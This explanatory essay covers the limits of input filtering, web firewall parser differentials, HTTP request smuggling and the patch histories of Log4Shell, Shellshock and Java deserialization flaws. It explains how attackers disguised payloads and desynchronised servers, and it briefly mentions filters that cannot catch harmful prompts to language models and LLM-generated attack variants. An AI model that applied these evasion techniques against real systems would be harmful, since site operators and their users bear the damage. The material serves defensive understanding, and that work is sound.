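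Checking what programs do instead of how they look did not solve the problem in general. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, because it modifies a program to include an evolved copy of itself. The compiler uses the same system services as a malicious program, and whether a given use is legitimate depends on its input.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the input language can express any computation, programs have unlimited time and memory, and the filter always finishes and is right about every program. Cohen (1987) himself stated the assumption about the language in *Computer Viruses*, noting that a system that can only display files cannot spread a virus because it cannot modify anything. He thought such a system might suit fixed databases or mail, though it would be useless for writing software.

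A filter can also avoid the limit if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. It can then always block every harmful one. Amer and colleagues proved that if every string is a possible output and no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem counts strings, not how often anyone sends them, and the report notes that it sets no minimum on the average error rate. A company that runs only ten scripts can compare each incoming script with its ten approved copies. If the approved scripts are safe, this check blocks every harmful script and is still usable, even when the scripting language can express any computation.

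*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Detectors can still work well on the programs people actually encounter. But limited computing power can also be an obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some specially constructed language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

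The theoretical limits do not apply to finite input languages. A field for a two-letter country code has 26 × 26 = 676 possible values, and a programmer can check all of them. A length limit makes any input language finite, but this often doesn't help in practice, because there are more hundred-letter texts than anyone could list, and someone would still have to work out what each one does.

The limits also don't apply to simple languages with infinitely many strings. The imaginary template language has no loops and no way to store text for later, so canonicalization always finishes and gives the right answer. If the language had loops and variables, a template could assemble the word "wipe" from pieces during a long calculation, and in general no filter could predict from the text whether it would.

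### Keeping the input language simple

If simple languages allow complete checks and general ones do not, designers can make their systems safer by choosing simpler languages for input. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues developed this idea into an approach called language-theoretic security in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011). They treat a program's valid inputs as a language and the code that checks input as a recognizer, which should accept everything in the language and nothing else. They argue that much insecurity comes from recognizers that are too weak for their languages or from languages that no recognizer can handle.

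They measure this with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. Regular languages are at the bottom. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognize them, and so can a regular expression. Context-free languages allow nesting, as in matched parentheses, and need a machine with a stack, which is memory that can track how many parentheses are open. Languages at the top require a general-purpose computer, and for some of them, no program that accepts every valid input can also reject every invalid one.

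Format strings in the programming language C are a favourable case for string filters. They contain placeholders where the program inserts values, and an attacker who controls the string can use these to read or overwrite memory. Although the placeholders work as C's designers intended, a filter can fully cover this vulnerability. Sassaman and colleagues point out in a 2011 technical report that the placeholder syntax is a regular language. The strings without any placeholder also form a regular language, because if a regular expression can describe a set of strings, another can describe all the strings outside it. A short check can therefore accept exactly the inputs that contain no placeholders.

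SQL, the language of database commands, is a harder case because it allows nested parentheses and commands inside commands, which a regular expression cannot recognize. Some research tools nevertheless used regular patterns to describe acceptable queries, and one team defended this by saying it had not found code that built nested text in practice. Sassaman and colleagues replied that they had found four rules that allow nesting in PostgreSQL's grammar.

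The article goes further and says that SQL became impossible to validate when it acquired a recursive clause that made it capable of any computation. As stated, this confuses checking whether a text is a well-formed SQL command with predicting what the command will do. Well-formedness is still decidable, and the same group's technical report notes that PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite all use grammars from an easily parsed class. The recursive clause made it undecidable, in general, what a command will do when it runs.

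The group's remedy works without answering that harder question. An application usually sends only a few kinds of query. Dejector, a tool that Patterson presented with Robert Hansen in 2005, takes a set of known good queries and reduces the SQL grammar to the rules needed to produce them. A program built from this smaller grammar then checks every query after the application has inserted the visitor's text. If the text has changed the query's structure, the program rejects the query, however the attacker spelled the text.

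The article claims that this approach provides complete security against SQL injection. The claim is reasonable for attacks that change a query's structure, provided the checker parses SQL exactly as the database does. Dejector met this condition by using PostgreSQL's own grammar, which tied it to a particular revision of the database's parser. Dejector would not stop a visitor from entering somebody else's account number, because the query would keep its approved structure.

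Simpler input languages also give up power that people want, as Cohen observed about systems that only display files, and the article's general advice can obscure this. The advice to ask for the weakest language that does the job is most useful to someone designing a new format, and much less useful to someone who has to protect a browser.

### Blocklist, allowlist and escaping

Whoever writes a blocklist has to anticipate every form an attack might take, and the filter accepts any attack the list misses without anyone noticing. MITRE therefore recommends checking for disallowed inputs only to detect suspicious activity, alongside other protection.

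An allowlist describes legitimate input and refuses everything else. It is complete if it permits no string in the attack set. The author needs to know what users send, which is usually easier than knowing what attackers might invent. If the list omits a legitimate input, the user who sends it gets an error message and may complain, so the mistake tends to be noticed. For the template language, an allowlist could require that only letters and spaces remain after canonicalization. It would then refuse "^wipe" from the day the new notation appeared, without an update to the filter.

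A narrow allowlist helps more than a broad one. MITRE gives the example of a colour field that should accept only words such as "red" and "blue". An allowlist of letters would also accept "boat". *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a narrow allowlist for AI agents. The allowlist replaces free text from outside agents with a fixed set of fields, many of which accept only predefined values, so an outsider cannot add a new kind of instruction. A comment box, where people may write almost anything, needs an allowlist of characters so broad that it excludes few attacks.

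Escaping suits free text better, because it rewrites special characters so that the interpreter reads the whole input as plain data, without having to separate good strings from bad ones. Suppose the template language prints everything between quotation marks exactly as written, except that it prints a doubled quotation mark as a single one. The company can then double any quotation marks in a customer's text and put the result in quotation marks. "Wipe", "w(i)pe" and "^wipe" would all be printed as words. The programmer needs to know only the rule for where quoted text ends and doesn't have to list dangerous commands or their spellings.

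In the model, escaping replaces each string s with another string e(s), and it is complete if I(e(s)) is harmless for every s. It can also be perfectly usable, since customers can write whatever they like. It fails if the programmer overlooks a special character, as happened in an SQL protection scheme that left out the backslash. It can also fail if the programmer escapes for the wrong interpreter. In one of MITRE's examples, a program escapes text for a web page and then uses it in an operating-system command. The web page's escape codes end in a semicolon, which the operating system treats as a separator between commands, so the escaping adds the character an attacker needs.

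Some interpreters offer no way to mark input as data. The old telephone trunks had no signal meaning that the next tone was only sound, so tones could not be escaped. Escaping also cannot help where users are supposed to send commands. A forum that lets its members write in bold has to interpret some of their markup, so its programmers must again choose which tags and attributes to allow, as in the last step of Christey's example.

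## When two programs read the same request differently

Many websites sit behind a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that blocks incoming requests that match attack patterns. To check what a visitor typed into a form, the firewall must first find where each field begins and ends. The application then repeats this step with its own code. If the two programs divide the request differently, the application acts on different text from what the firewall checked, so the firewall can miss an attack even when it matches one of its patterns.

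This is a parser differential, like the mismatch over character encodings in PostgreSQL. MITRE's *CWE-436* classes it as an "interpretation conflict", in which one product handles input differently from another and acts on a wrong assumption about what the other is doing. MITRE finds these conflicts mostly in intermediaries such as proxies, firewalls and antivirus software. For example, one antivirus product missed malicious messages that had a space before the colon in a header. The standard did not allow the space, but some mail programs accepted it.

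Two programs can read the same request differently even if neither is faulty. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith note that each component may look free of bugs when examined alone. In *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks*, Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2025) trace many disagreements between web servers to a complex and partly ambiguous specification. Developers fill the gaps in different but reasonable ways.

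In the earlier model, a filter reads a string s as F(s) and the application reads it as B(s). The filter bases its decision on F(s), but the harm depends on B(s), so even a filter that recognises every dangerous reading will pass a string if F(s) is harmless and B(s) is not. Dejector avoided this by using the database's own grammar, but a commercial firewall protects thousands of different applications. If two of them read the same string differently, a firewall with a single reading must disagree with at least one. It can refuse every string that has more than one plausible reading, but it will then also block some harmless software that is old or carelessly written.

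### Measuring the disagreements

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for such disagreements in five widely used firewalls: those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, and the open-source ModSecurity. They began with simple attacks that the firewalls' standard rules blocked. A program then altered everything in the request except the attack, for instance by dropping a line break or putting a stray character in a field name. It sent 373,670 requests through the firewalls to small test applications built with popular web frameworks.

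A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework then recovered the attack text intact. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, because most of the firewalls let through malformed requests that they could not parse.

In one successful request, the header declared two different markers for separating the form's fields, one written plainly and the other split into pieces under an old rule for long values. The firewall used the plain marker and read a harmless field, while the framework joined the pieces, used the resulting marker and read the attack.

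After discarding alterations that made no difference, the researchers had 1,207 distinct bypasses. This count is a poor measure of what share of real attacks gets through, since inserting two different stray characters at the same spot counts as two bypasses. The bypasses fell into 24 classes by technique, and every framework was vulnerable to at least one class. The abstract lists AWS among the bypassed firewalls, but the detailed results show no bypass of it.

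Many of these tricks need a particular data format, so the researchers also checked whether attackers could choose it. They took 100 password-reset pages from popular websites, dropped about half for practical reasons, and resubmitted ordinary form requests to the rest in the format used for file uploads. More than 90% of the tested sites accepted both formats, but the test covered at most about fifty sites and only password-reset pages.

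The team also built a proxy that canonicalizes requests. It parses each request with a strict parser generated from the official grammar, then writes a new one containing only the necessary parts. Of 63 sampled bypasses, the proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. This is good evidence that strict parsing can close the gap, although the prototype handles only one data format. The researchers checked that the proxy accepted valid requests from three projects' test suites, but these are much tidier than a live website's traffic.

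### Where one request ends

In the firewall tests, the two programs interpreted the contents of a request differently. When programs differ on where a request ends, the result can be worse because it affects other people's requests.

Browsers request web pages using a protocol called HTTP. A request consists of headers, which are short lines of information such as the site's name, and sometimes a body, such as a completed form. On a large website, a front-end server receives requests and passes them to a back-end server that produces the pages. To save time, the front-end server keeps a connection to the back-end server open and sends different visitors' requests along it one after another.

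HTTP/1.1 puts no marker between requests, so each server has to calculate where one ends. A Content-Length header gives the size of the body in bytes. A Transfer-Encoding header can instead mean that the body comes in chunks, each preceded by its size, with an empty chunk at the end. Senders need chunks when they start transmitting before they know the full length. A request with neither header has no body.

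Two servers can disagree about where a request ends if it contains both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header. The standard gives priority to Transfer-Encoding, but *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) lists several reasons why servers still disagree. One server may be older than the rule, or may accept a misspelt header that the other ignores.

Suppose an attacker sends a request whose Content-Length header gives a body of 40 bytes, but the first five bytes of that body are the empty chunk that marks the end of a chunked body. The front-end uses Content-Length and forwards all 40 bytes. The back-end reads the body as chunks, stops after five bytes, and treats the other 35 as the start of the next request. When another visitor's request arrives on the same connection, the back-end appends it to those 35 bytes, so that visitor's request now begins with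 text the attacker wrote.

This attack is called HTTP request smuggling. It is also called a desync attack, because the servers fall out of sync. The attacker may be able to get a forbidden request past a firewall that treated it as body text. The back-end may also start sending responses to the wrong people, which can log users into each other's accounts. If the front-end keeps copies of responses in a cache for later visitors, the attacker may be able to plant malicious code there. Encryption does not help, as PortSwigger's *HTTP/1 Must Die* points out.

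### Fixes that hid the flaw

Researchers described request smuggling in the mid-2000s, but the industry largely forgot it. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which makes web security testing tools, revived the subject in 2019 and twice used the technique to compromise PayPal's login page. Vendors responded with stricter parsers and new firewall rules. In his 2025 paper *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle argued that six years of such measures had hidden the problem without removing it.

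Kettle's best evidence concerns the standard test, in which a tester sends a request with a lightly disguised Transfer-Encoding header and watches for an effect on a second, ordinary request. This used to work on a vast number of websites. Firewalls now use regular expressions to recognise the disguised header, or anything in a body that resembles a request, so the test often misses websites whose servers still disagree. The owner then concludes that the site is safe, though Kettle warns that a tiny change can show otherwise.

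Kettle's new scanner checks whether two servers read a request differently, instead of trying a known attack. It sends a header in its normal form, in a slightly disguised form and with a meaningless name, and compares the replies. If only the disguised header produces a certain reply, one server has probably recognised it and another has not.

With this method, Kettle found that a variant widely regarded as unexploitable was dangerous. In that variant, the front-end treats the request as having no body and waits for a response, while the back-end waits for a body, until the connection times out. Kettle found ways to break this deadlock by making the back-end respond early. He and a team of bounty hunters found further variants using Expect, an old header that lets a client check whether the server will accept a body before sending it.

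The largest case was a desync inside the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays and caches traffic for other people's sites. Kettle says it exposed more than 24 million websites to complete takeover. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, found it by accident while testing a single website behind Cloudflare, when his attack hijacked visitors to unrelated sites, including some banks.

Cloudflare's *Resolving a request smuggling vulnerability in Pingora* gives a narrower picture. The fault was in a new component that Cloudflare was introducing for part of its free-plan traffic. When the component answered from its cache, it failed to discard the request's body, then read that body as the next request. Cloudflare took the component out of service within 22 hours of the report and found no evidence of exploitation. The 24 million figure should not be read as a number of victims, but the accounts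 are compatible if it is the number of sites an attacker could have reached.

Companies pay bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and Kettle treats the money as evidence of the danger. His printed paper puts the total at roughly $276,000, and the web version of *HTTP/1.1 must die* puts it at slightly over $350,000. Most of it came from one fault at Akamai, another company that relays web traffic, for which bounty hunters collected 74 payments worth $221,000. The total is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate flaws, but it does show how many businesses can depend on one provider's parser. Akamai took 65 days to fix the fault completely after Kettle contacted it.

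AWS's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, failed to recognise certain malformed headers that Microsoft's web server accepted. AWS already knew this when Kettle reported it, and told him it would not change the default because it did not want to break compatibility with very old clients that send malformed requests. Customers can protect themselves by changing two settings. The compatibility problem is real, but the default puts customers at risk when they may never have heard of the issue and many of them may not have such old clients.

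Pingora, the Cloudflare software behind the 2025 incident, also accepted some non-standard requests by design because certain customers had old systems. Cloudflare's *Fixing request smuggling vulnerabilities in Pingora OSS deployments* (2026) reported new smuggling flaws in the public version of Pingora, though they did not affect the company's own network. Cloudflare is now making strict compliance the default, reasoning that few other users have to handle traffic as varied as its own.

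Request smuggling gives a mixed result on the perfect-implementation test. The individual faults are mostly bugs. Kettle concedes that all the attacks in his 2025 paper exploited implementation flaws, and a flawless Pingora would have discarded the leftover body. But HTTP/1.1 also has a design flaw. It relies on parsing alone to separate one visitor's request from the next, so small parsing mistakes become takeovers. Topcuoglu and colleagues go further, arguing that even bug-free servers can read the same request differently.

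### Automating the search for variants

Kettle predicted that more variants would follow, and then built a system to find them. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes how the system split 138 RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. It fed these to language models and asked for unusual requests inspired by each fragment, which produced 30,000 distinct candidates.

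The system tried these on 30,000 websites whose owners permit security testing. It sent an ordinary request with a predictable reply, sent a candidate over a separate connection, and checked whether the ordinary request started getting a different reply. Because the test checks only for interference between requests, it can detect kinds of desync that nobody has described. It found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, or about 2% if each was a separate website.

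The most productive candidate came from a sentence about a content type meant for server responses. When the system put that content type in a request, several server programs failed to identify the request's body correctly. This exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's. The AI suggested, and Kettle confirmed, that some servers use the same code to parse requests and responses, and so apply rules meant for one to the other.

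A person reading the standard would probably have skipped that sentence, and Kettle says he would have paid it little attention. Firewall rules that recognise known variants were always incomplete, but defenders could once hope that new variants would appear slowly. They have less reason to hope for that now that a machine can work through the standards line by line and test possible variants on live servers.

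### HTTP/2 between servers

Kettle's remedy is to replace HTTP/1.1 with HTTP/2 between the front-end and the back-end. HTTP/2 is a binary protocol that sends messages in frames with explicit boundaries. The front-end creates the frames it sends to the back-end, so a visitor cannot move a boundary by adding a contradictory header. This moves a control signal out of the material that outsiders can write, as the telephone network did with its separate signalling channel.

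Browsers can keep using HTTP/1.1 to reach the front-end, because different users rarely share those connections. The dangerous connection is the one between the front-end and the back-end. Many companies that advertise HTTP/2 accept it from browsers, but their front-ends convert each request to HTTP/1.1 for the back-end.

Kettle considers this conversion even more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another way to state the length. The front-end finds the end of the message from the HTTP/2 frames, so it doesn't need an HTTP/1.1 length header. The visitor may include one anyway, with a different length. If the front-end copies that header into the converted request, the back-end relies on it, and the two servers again place the end of the message at different points.

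In 2025, several major products, including nginx and Akamai's, could not yet use HTTP/2 to communicate with the back-end. The protocol is also harder to implement, and Kettle expects bugs in it, though he thinks far fewer will be exploitable. Topcuoglu and colleagues add that HTTP/2 does not fix other parser differentials. A cache and a back-end can still interpret the same address differently. The back-end may then return a visitor's private account page while the cache treats it as a harmless image and stores it where anyone can fetch it.

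### The firewall makers' reply

F5 sells web application firewalls, so its reply to Kettle, *HTTP/1.1's Limitations*, is a vendor's view of its own product. F5 says that strict protocol enforcement, header normalization and attack signatures keep customers safe even if they stay with HTTP/1.1. Its firewall rejects any request that contains both length headers, and any GET request (the kind that fetches a page) that has a body. But F5 still recommends HTTP/2 between servers as "the best solution".

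Some of these measures are much stronger than others. The rule against two length headers removes a whole source of ambiguity, however an attacker writes the rest of the request. The ban on bodies in GET requests, which Kettle also recommends, is similar. But F5 also relies on signatures, such as one for a space between a header's name and its colon, and these match particular disguises, as the rules that defeated Kettle's old test did.

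The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Kettle accepts that robust validation and normalization would help, but complains that companies are too afraid of breaking old clients to switch them on. The WAFFLED experiment supports F5 on this point.

However, strict parsing at the front is not enough if the back-end misreads a well-formed request. The request that set off Cloudflare's 2025 fault complied with the standard. F5's ban on bodies in GET requests would have stopped Cloudflare's published example, but only because the ban is stricter than the standard. The most productive trigger of 2026 used a POST request, which normally has a body, with a single, consistent length. To stop it, a firewall would already need a rule that treated the request's odd content type as dangerous. Kettle also traced one 2026 vulnerability, at an airport, to F5's own BIG-IP product line, but he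 does not say whether its firewall was switched on.

Topcuoglu and colleagues explain that a check at a single point is limited because the firewall has no information about how the other servers will read the request. In their alternative, each server attaches a tamper-proof record of how it read the address, the site's name and the length. The next server compares this record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. The researchers, one of whom works at Akamai, built versions for five common server products and tested the design on three attacks based on real cases. Site operators would have to add it to their servers before it could protect anyone.

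## Successive patches in Log4j, Bash and Java deserialization

In three well-documented cases, developers had to revise their first repair within about a week, even though they could change how their program read requests. A firewall lacks that advantage and has to work out how the program behind it will read a request. Some of the developers' repairs blocked payloads of a known form, and others corrected code to make the program behave as intended. The repairs that held up best changed the trust model by limiting whose text could reach a dangerous feature.

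### Log4j: lookups in log messages

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of events. For example, a website might log the name a visitor types into its login form. Log4j also had a feature called lookups. If a developer wrote an expression in braces after a dollar sign, Log4j replaced it with a value such as the date or the Java version.

In 2013, a user asked for Log4j lookups that worked with JNDI, Java's interface for finding things by name in a directory. The user wanted fuller logs without having to program each item separately. Everson, Cheng and Zhang's *Log4shell* traces the vulnerability now known as Log4Shell to this request. The directory could be on any computer, and its answer could include Java code, which the program would run. Log4j also evaluated lookups in the text it logged, including text supplied by strangers. An attacker could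 therefore type a JNDI lookup that named their own server into a login form, and make the website download and run a program from that server.

Log4Shell was a design-level vulnerability, because the lookups worked as their developers had intended. It combined two decisions that the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, treats as separate problems. One was to let JNDI fetch code from any server. The other was to evaluate expressions in logged text. That would have been a security problem even without JNDI, because an outsider could use other lookups to copy private data into the logs.

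A tweet made the Log4j vulnerability public at 14:25 UTC on 9 December 2021. Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion* reports that Cloudflare's firewall recorded the first attempt to exploit it after the tweet nine minutes later, in a request to a gaming website. Cloudflare also found three attempts made on 1 December, eight days before the tweet.

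Many companies could not update all their systems at once, so they relied on firewalls in the meantime. The first rules blocked payloads that contained the opening of a JNDI lookup followed by one of a few protocol names. This worked at first because attackers all wrote the payload in much the same way.

Attackers then began to disguise the attack string. Some used the standard encodings for web addresses, which a competent firewall decodes before checking the text. Others used Log4j's own lookups. One lookup converts text to lower case, turning "H" into "h". Lookups can also have a default value, so looking up a variable that does not exist, with "i" as the default, produces "i". Graham-Cumming and Martinho showed that a string of such expressions would appear in the log as "hide", although that word was not in the input. Attackers assembled the letters of "jndi" in the same way, sometimes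 with one lookup inside another.

Disguised payloads were fairly rare for the first couple of days and then became common. Attempts multiplied quickly, and the average number of requests Cloudflare blocked rose from 5,483 a minute on 10 December to 27,439 on 12 December. These figures don't measure how many requests got past the firewall or how many were hostile. Fastly's *Log4Shell attacks (CVE-2021-44228) insights*, which covers 9 to 14 December, found that 91% of the distinct attack addresses used one of four testing sites. Both attackers and legitimate researchers use such sites.

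Graham-Cumming and Martinho concluded that firewall makers should treat any dollar sign followed by an opening brace as suspicious. This is a much better rule than searching for "jndi", because every lookup begins with those two characters, however an attacker writes the rest. But it can block harmless text containing them, and it works only if the firewall has fully decoded the request. Everson and colleagues point out that an application may receive a value in Base64, an encoding that uses only 64 ordinary characters, and decode it before logging it. They doubt that a firewall could catch every disguise without a high risk of blocking legitimate traffic.

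Text can also reach a log without passing through the firewall. Security products keep logs too, and Everson and colleagues describe how a product that used Log4j to record a suspicious message would run the payload in that message.

### Log4j: four releases in a month

Apache's developers issued four releases for current versions of Java, which Everson and colleagues date to 6, 13, 17 and 27 December.

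Version 2.15.0 changed part of the trust model by switching off lookups in log messages by default and limiting JNDI connections to the same computer unless an administrator permitted others. Log messages were the usual route for outsiders' text, but administrators can also put lookups in Log4j's configuration, for instance to add the current user's login ID to every line. If a visitor chose that ID and put a JNDI lookup in it, Log4j still evaluated the lookup.

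On 14 December, The Register (2021) described the remaining problem as moderate because it affected only unusual configurations. Apache initially scored it 3.7 out of 10, but raised the score to 9.0 after researchers found further exploits, including ways around the limit on connections, and ran code remotely on macOS and several versions of Linux. Apache also had to withdraw its advice to people who could not upgrade. It had told them to use a setting that disabled lookups in messages, but some logging functions evaluated them anyway.

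Log4j 2.16.0 changed the trust model more fully by removing message lookups and turning off JNDI by default. Removing lookups avoided the risk that a setting would be wrong or that a developer would overlook a place where the code should check it.

Lookups in the configuration still worked, and a visitor could exploit them to crash some programs. If the visitor submitted a value that referred to itself, Log4j would run out of stack memory trying to expand it. Version 2.17.0 fixed this by narrowing the trust model again, so that Log4j expands nested lookups only when they come from the configuration. The release also stopped JNDI from using LDAP, the directory protocol that Fastly saw in over 86% of attacks.

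Version 2.17.1 dealt with an attack that required permission to change Log4j's configuration. Everson and colleagues note that anyone with this permission already controlled the server. Apache's security page documents part of Log4j's trust model by excluding new reports that assume such access.

Everson and colleagues also concluded that, while the patches kept changing, companies could have protected themselves by restricting their servers' outgoing connections. An attacker could run code only if the victim's server contacted another server, no matter how the payload was spelled.

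### Bash: functions in environment variables

Bash is a shell, a program that runs the commands a user types or a script contains, and is widely used on Linux and macOS. Users can define functions, which are named groups of commands, and pass them to other copies of Bash through environment variables. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program passes to the programs it starts.

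When Bash started, it checked all its environment variables and read any value that began with a certain four-character sequence as a function. *Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) uses change logs and old messages to show that Brian Fox, then Bash's lead developer, added this feature on 5 August 1989. Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, later remarked that nobody seemed to have considered that a value might come from an untrusted source. But web servers came to use CGI, a convention that puts parts of a visitor's request into environment variables before starting a program to answer it.

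On 12 September 2014, Stéphane Chazelas found that Bash also ran any commands that followed the function. A visitor could therefore send a request header that began like a function and ended with a command. If the website used Bash to answer the request, the server would run the command. The vulnerability became known as Shellshock.

Chazelas told Chet Ramey, who maintained Bash, and the security teams of several Linux distributions. They prepared a repair in private and released it on 24 September. Ramey had to issue five more patches in the next eleven days:

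| Patch | Date in 2014 | Change | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 September | Bash stops running commands placed after a function | Corrects code |
| 26 | 26 September | Fixes a second parsing error | Corrects code |
| 27 | 27 September | Bash accepts functions only from specially named variables | Changes the trust model |
| 28 | 1 October | Fixes two more parsing errors | Corrects code |
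| 29 | 2 October | Fixes another parsing error | Corrects code |
| 30 | 5 October | Fixes another parsing error | Corrects code |

After patch 25, Bash still parsed every variable that began like a function, so untrusted text still reached the parser. About seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google posted another way to make the parser run commands. Zalewski (2014), *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, reports running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, for a couple of hours on a single processor core. The fuzzer found two new vulnerabilities and three of the four that others had already reported.

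Bash contained about 100,000 lines of C code, and its developers had never meant the parser to withstand hostile input. Each parser fix corrected a real mistake, but the series worked like a blocklist because it closed one route at a time while attackers could look for the next. Wheeler complained on the developers' mailing lists on 26 September that this approach was "whack-a-mole".

Florian Weimer of Red Hat had posted a different repair the day before, drawing on suggestions by Zalewski and Eric Blake. It became patch 27, with small changes. Bash now looks for functions only in variables whose names begin with "BASH_FUNC_" and end with two percent signs. This works because a visitor to a website supplies the value of a variable, while the web server chooses the name. The name is therefore evidence of the variable's source that an outsider cannot fake. An attacker who could also choose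 the names would not need Shellshock, since other environment variables already control which programs a computer runs.

Red Hat sent Weimer's version to its customers on 26 September without waiting for the official patch. The parsing errors that Ramey fixed in October were no longer security problems on computers with the new naming rule. Zalewski says that the rule shields the parser from untrusted input but does not eliminate the parser's errors.

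### Which part of Shellshock was a bug

Bash was supposed to import only the function, so running the commands after it was a bug. But Bash read functions from any environment variable by design, and that mechanism worked as Fox had explained in a message in September 1989.

The design decision was dangerous mainly because it exposed the parser to strangers, so almost any parsing error might let them run commands. With a flawless parser, a visitor could still have created a function named after a request header, but a program was unlikely to call it by accident, and Weimer did not consider this an immediate vulnerability. The developers of ksh, another shell, had decided not to import functions, and ksh was not vulnerable.

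The early tests for Shellshock were as narrow as the early patches. They tried the first known payload, so a computer with only patch 25 passed. Zalewski and Paul Vixie produced a better test, which checks whether Bash will accept a function from an ordinary variable. It gives the right answer for several different repairs and does not need updating each time somebody finds another parsing error.

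Bash's developers could also have dropped the feature. Wheeler and Zalewski had both used Bash for years without knowing that the feature existed. Weimer searched Debian's software and found some programs that relied on it, mainly test tools. Edge (2014), in *Bash gets shellshocked*, points out that the naming rule let these programs keep working. NetBSD and FreeBSD chose a stricter fix that made their versions of Bash ignore functions in the environment unless a user asked for them. Christos Zoulas, who wrote that change, thought it unwise to expose the parser to the internet and "debug it live while being attacked".

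Wheeler would have preferred both measures together, because under the naming rule Bash still imports functions automatically, which is safe only while outsiders cannot set the special names. Even the compatible repair broke some software, because patch 27 also limited the characters allowed in function names, and Bash now rejected a form that Google's style guide had recommended.

### Java deserialization: how the attacks work

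Programs often save an object, such as a customer record, or send it to another program. Serialization turns the object into text or bytes, and deserialization rebuilds it. In Java, each object belongs to a class, which defines what data the object holds and what it can do. Jackson, a library that reads the JSON text format, and XStream, which reads XML, could both build an object of a class named in the incoming data.

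This is convenient for a program that handles many kinds of object. But some classes take actions, such as connecting to a server or loading more code, as soon as a library builds them or fills in their values. A stranger who writes the data can pick one of these classes, which security researchers call gadgets. A gadget usually comes from another library in the application and may work exactly as designed.

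In Jackson, the attack worked only if a developer had switched the feature on, the application accepted untrusted data, and it included a library with a gadget. Jackson's maintainers therefore argue that, strictly speaking, these cases should not have counted as vulnerabilities in their library. They accepted them as vulnerabilities because the methods that enabled the feature came with no warning, so developers were unlikely to know of the danger.

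### Jackson's blocklist and its allowlist

The maintainers began by blocking payloads, using a list of dangerous class names. According to F5's *Jackson-Databind*, their first blocklist, written in June 2017, contained one class, and they added more within an hour. In December, the list turned out to have missed dangerous classes in Spring, a widely used Java toolkit, and somebody found another gap soon afterwards.

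Spring's developers had the same problem because their security library could turn on Jackson's feature for an application. Spring's *CVE-2017-4995* warns that an attacker could use a gadget Jackson did not yet block, and says Spring Security should itself guard against unknown gadgets.

Jackson's list eventually held about 90 classes from 30 to 40 libraries. Its maintainers could not expect to finish it, because any library an application used might contain another gadget.

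Version 2.10, released in 2019, changed the trust model by adding methods that require the developer to supply an allowlist of classes. The older methods remained available with a warning in their documentation, and the maintainers planned to remove them in version 3.0.

stack.watch's *Jackson Databind*, an index of published vulnerabilities, gives these numbers of CVE entries for the part of Jackson that rebuilds objects:

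| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 26 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The table's entries for 2018 to 2023 total 70, the same as in another index, *jackson-databind*. They cover every kind of vulnerability in this part of the library, not only gadgets.

The number of entries peaked in 2020, the year after the allowlist appeared. Many applications were still using version 2.9, and the maintainers kept adding classes to its blocklist. Part of the later fall comes from stricter rules for accepting reports rather than from the allowlist. From 15 September 2020, the maintainers blocked a new gadget and requested a CVE number for it only if the class belonged to Java itself or to a library that at least 20 others used. During 2021 they raised that threshold in steps to 2,000 libraries, and after that year they accepted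 no more reports of this type.

None of the six entries from 2022 and 2023 describes a way around the allowlist. Five describe ways to crash a program or use up its resources, and the sixth describes gadgets that the old blocklist had missed.

That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because the allowlist had been flawed since it was introduced in 2019. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54512* (2026) describes how Jackson checked the class of a container, such as a list, but not the classes named inside it. This was one of seven vulnerabilities from a single researcher that were published together in June 2026. Foojay's *7 New Vulnerabilities in Jackson in One Day* (2026) presents them as an example of AI-assisted research, though it does not document how the researcher worked. The years without new entries may therefore be due at least partly to a lack of searching.

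Four of the 17 entries for 2026 concern failures in the checks that restrict which classes Jackson may instantiate. Developers can fix these enforcement errors without trying to list every dangerous class in every Java library. The fixes can still be incomplete, as the June one was, according to an entry from 28 October.

### XStream's blocklist and its allowlist

XStream had a similar problem for longer. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Xstream Project* lists a vulnerability with a 2013 CVE number that let an attacker run commands on the computer. Version 1.4.10 reintroduced it, and the next version fixed it again.

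In November 2020, another vulnerability affected applications that used XStream's default blocklist. Debian fixed it on 1 December and strongly recommended an allowlist, because the blocklist probably missed other combinations of classes. Debian had to release another security update for XStream on 31 December.

XStream's maintainers gave up on the blocklist the following summer. Version 1.4.18, released on 22 August 2021, dealt with 14 CVE entries and made an allowlist the default. Tenable's *CVE-2021-39154* explains that a blocklist "cannot be secured for general purpose". The Linux distribution openSUSE (2021) did not adopt the release until 28 September, more than five weeks after it came out.

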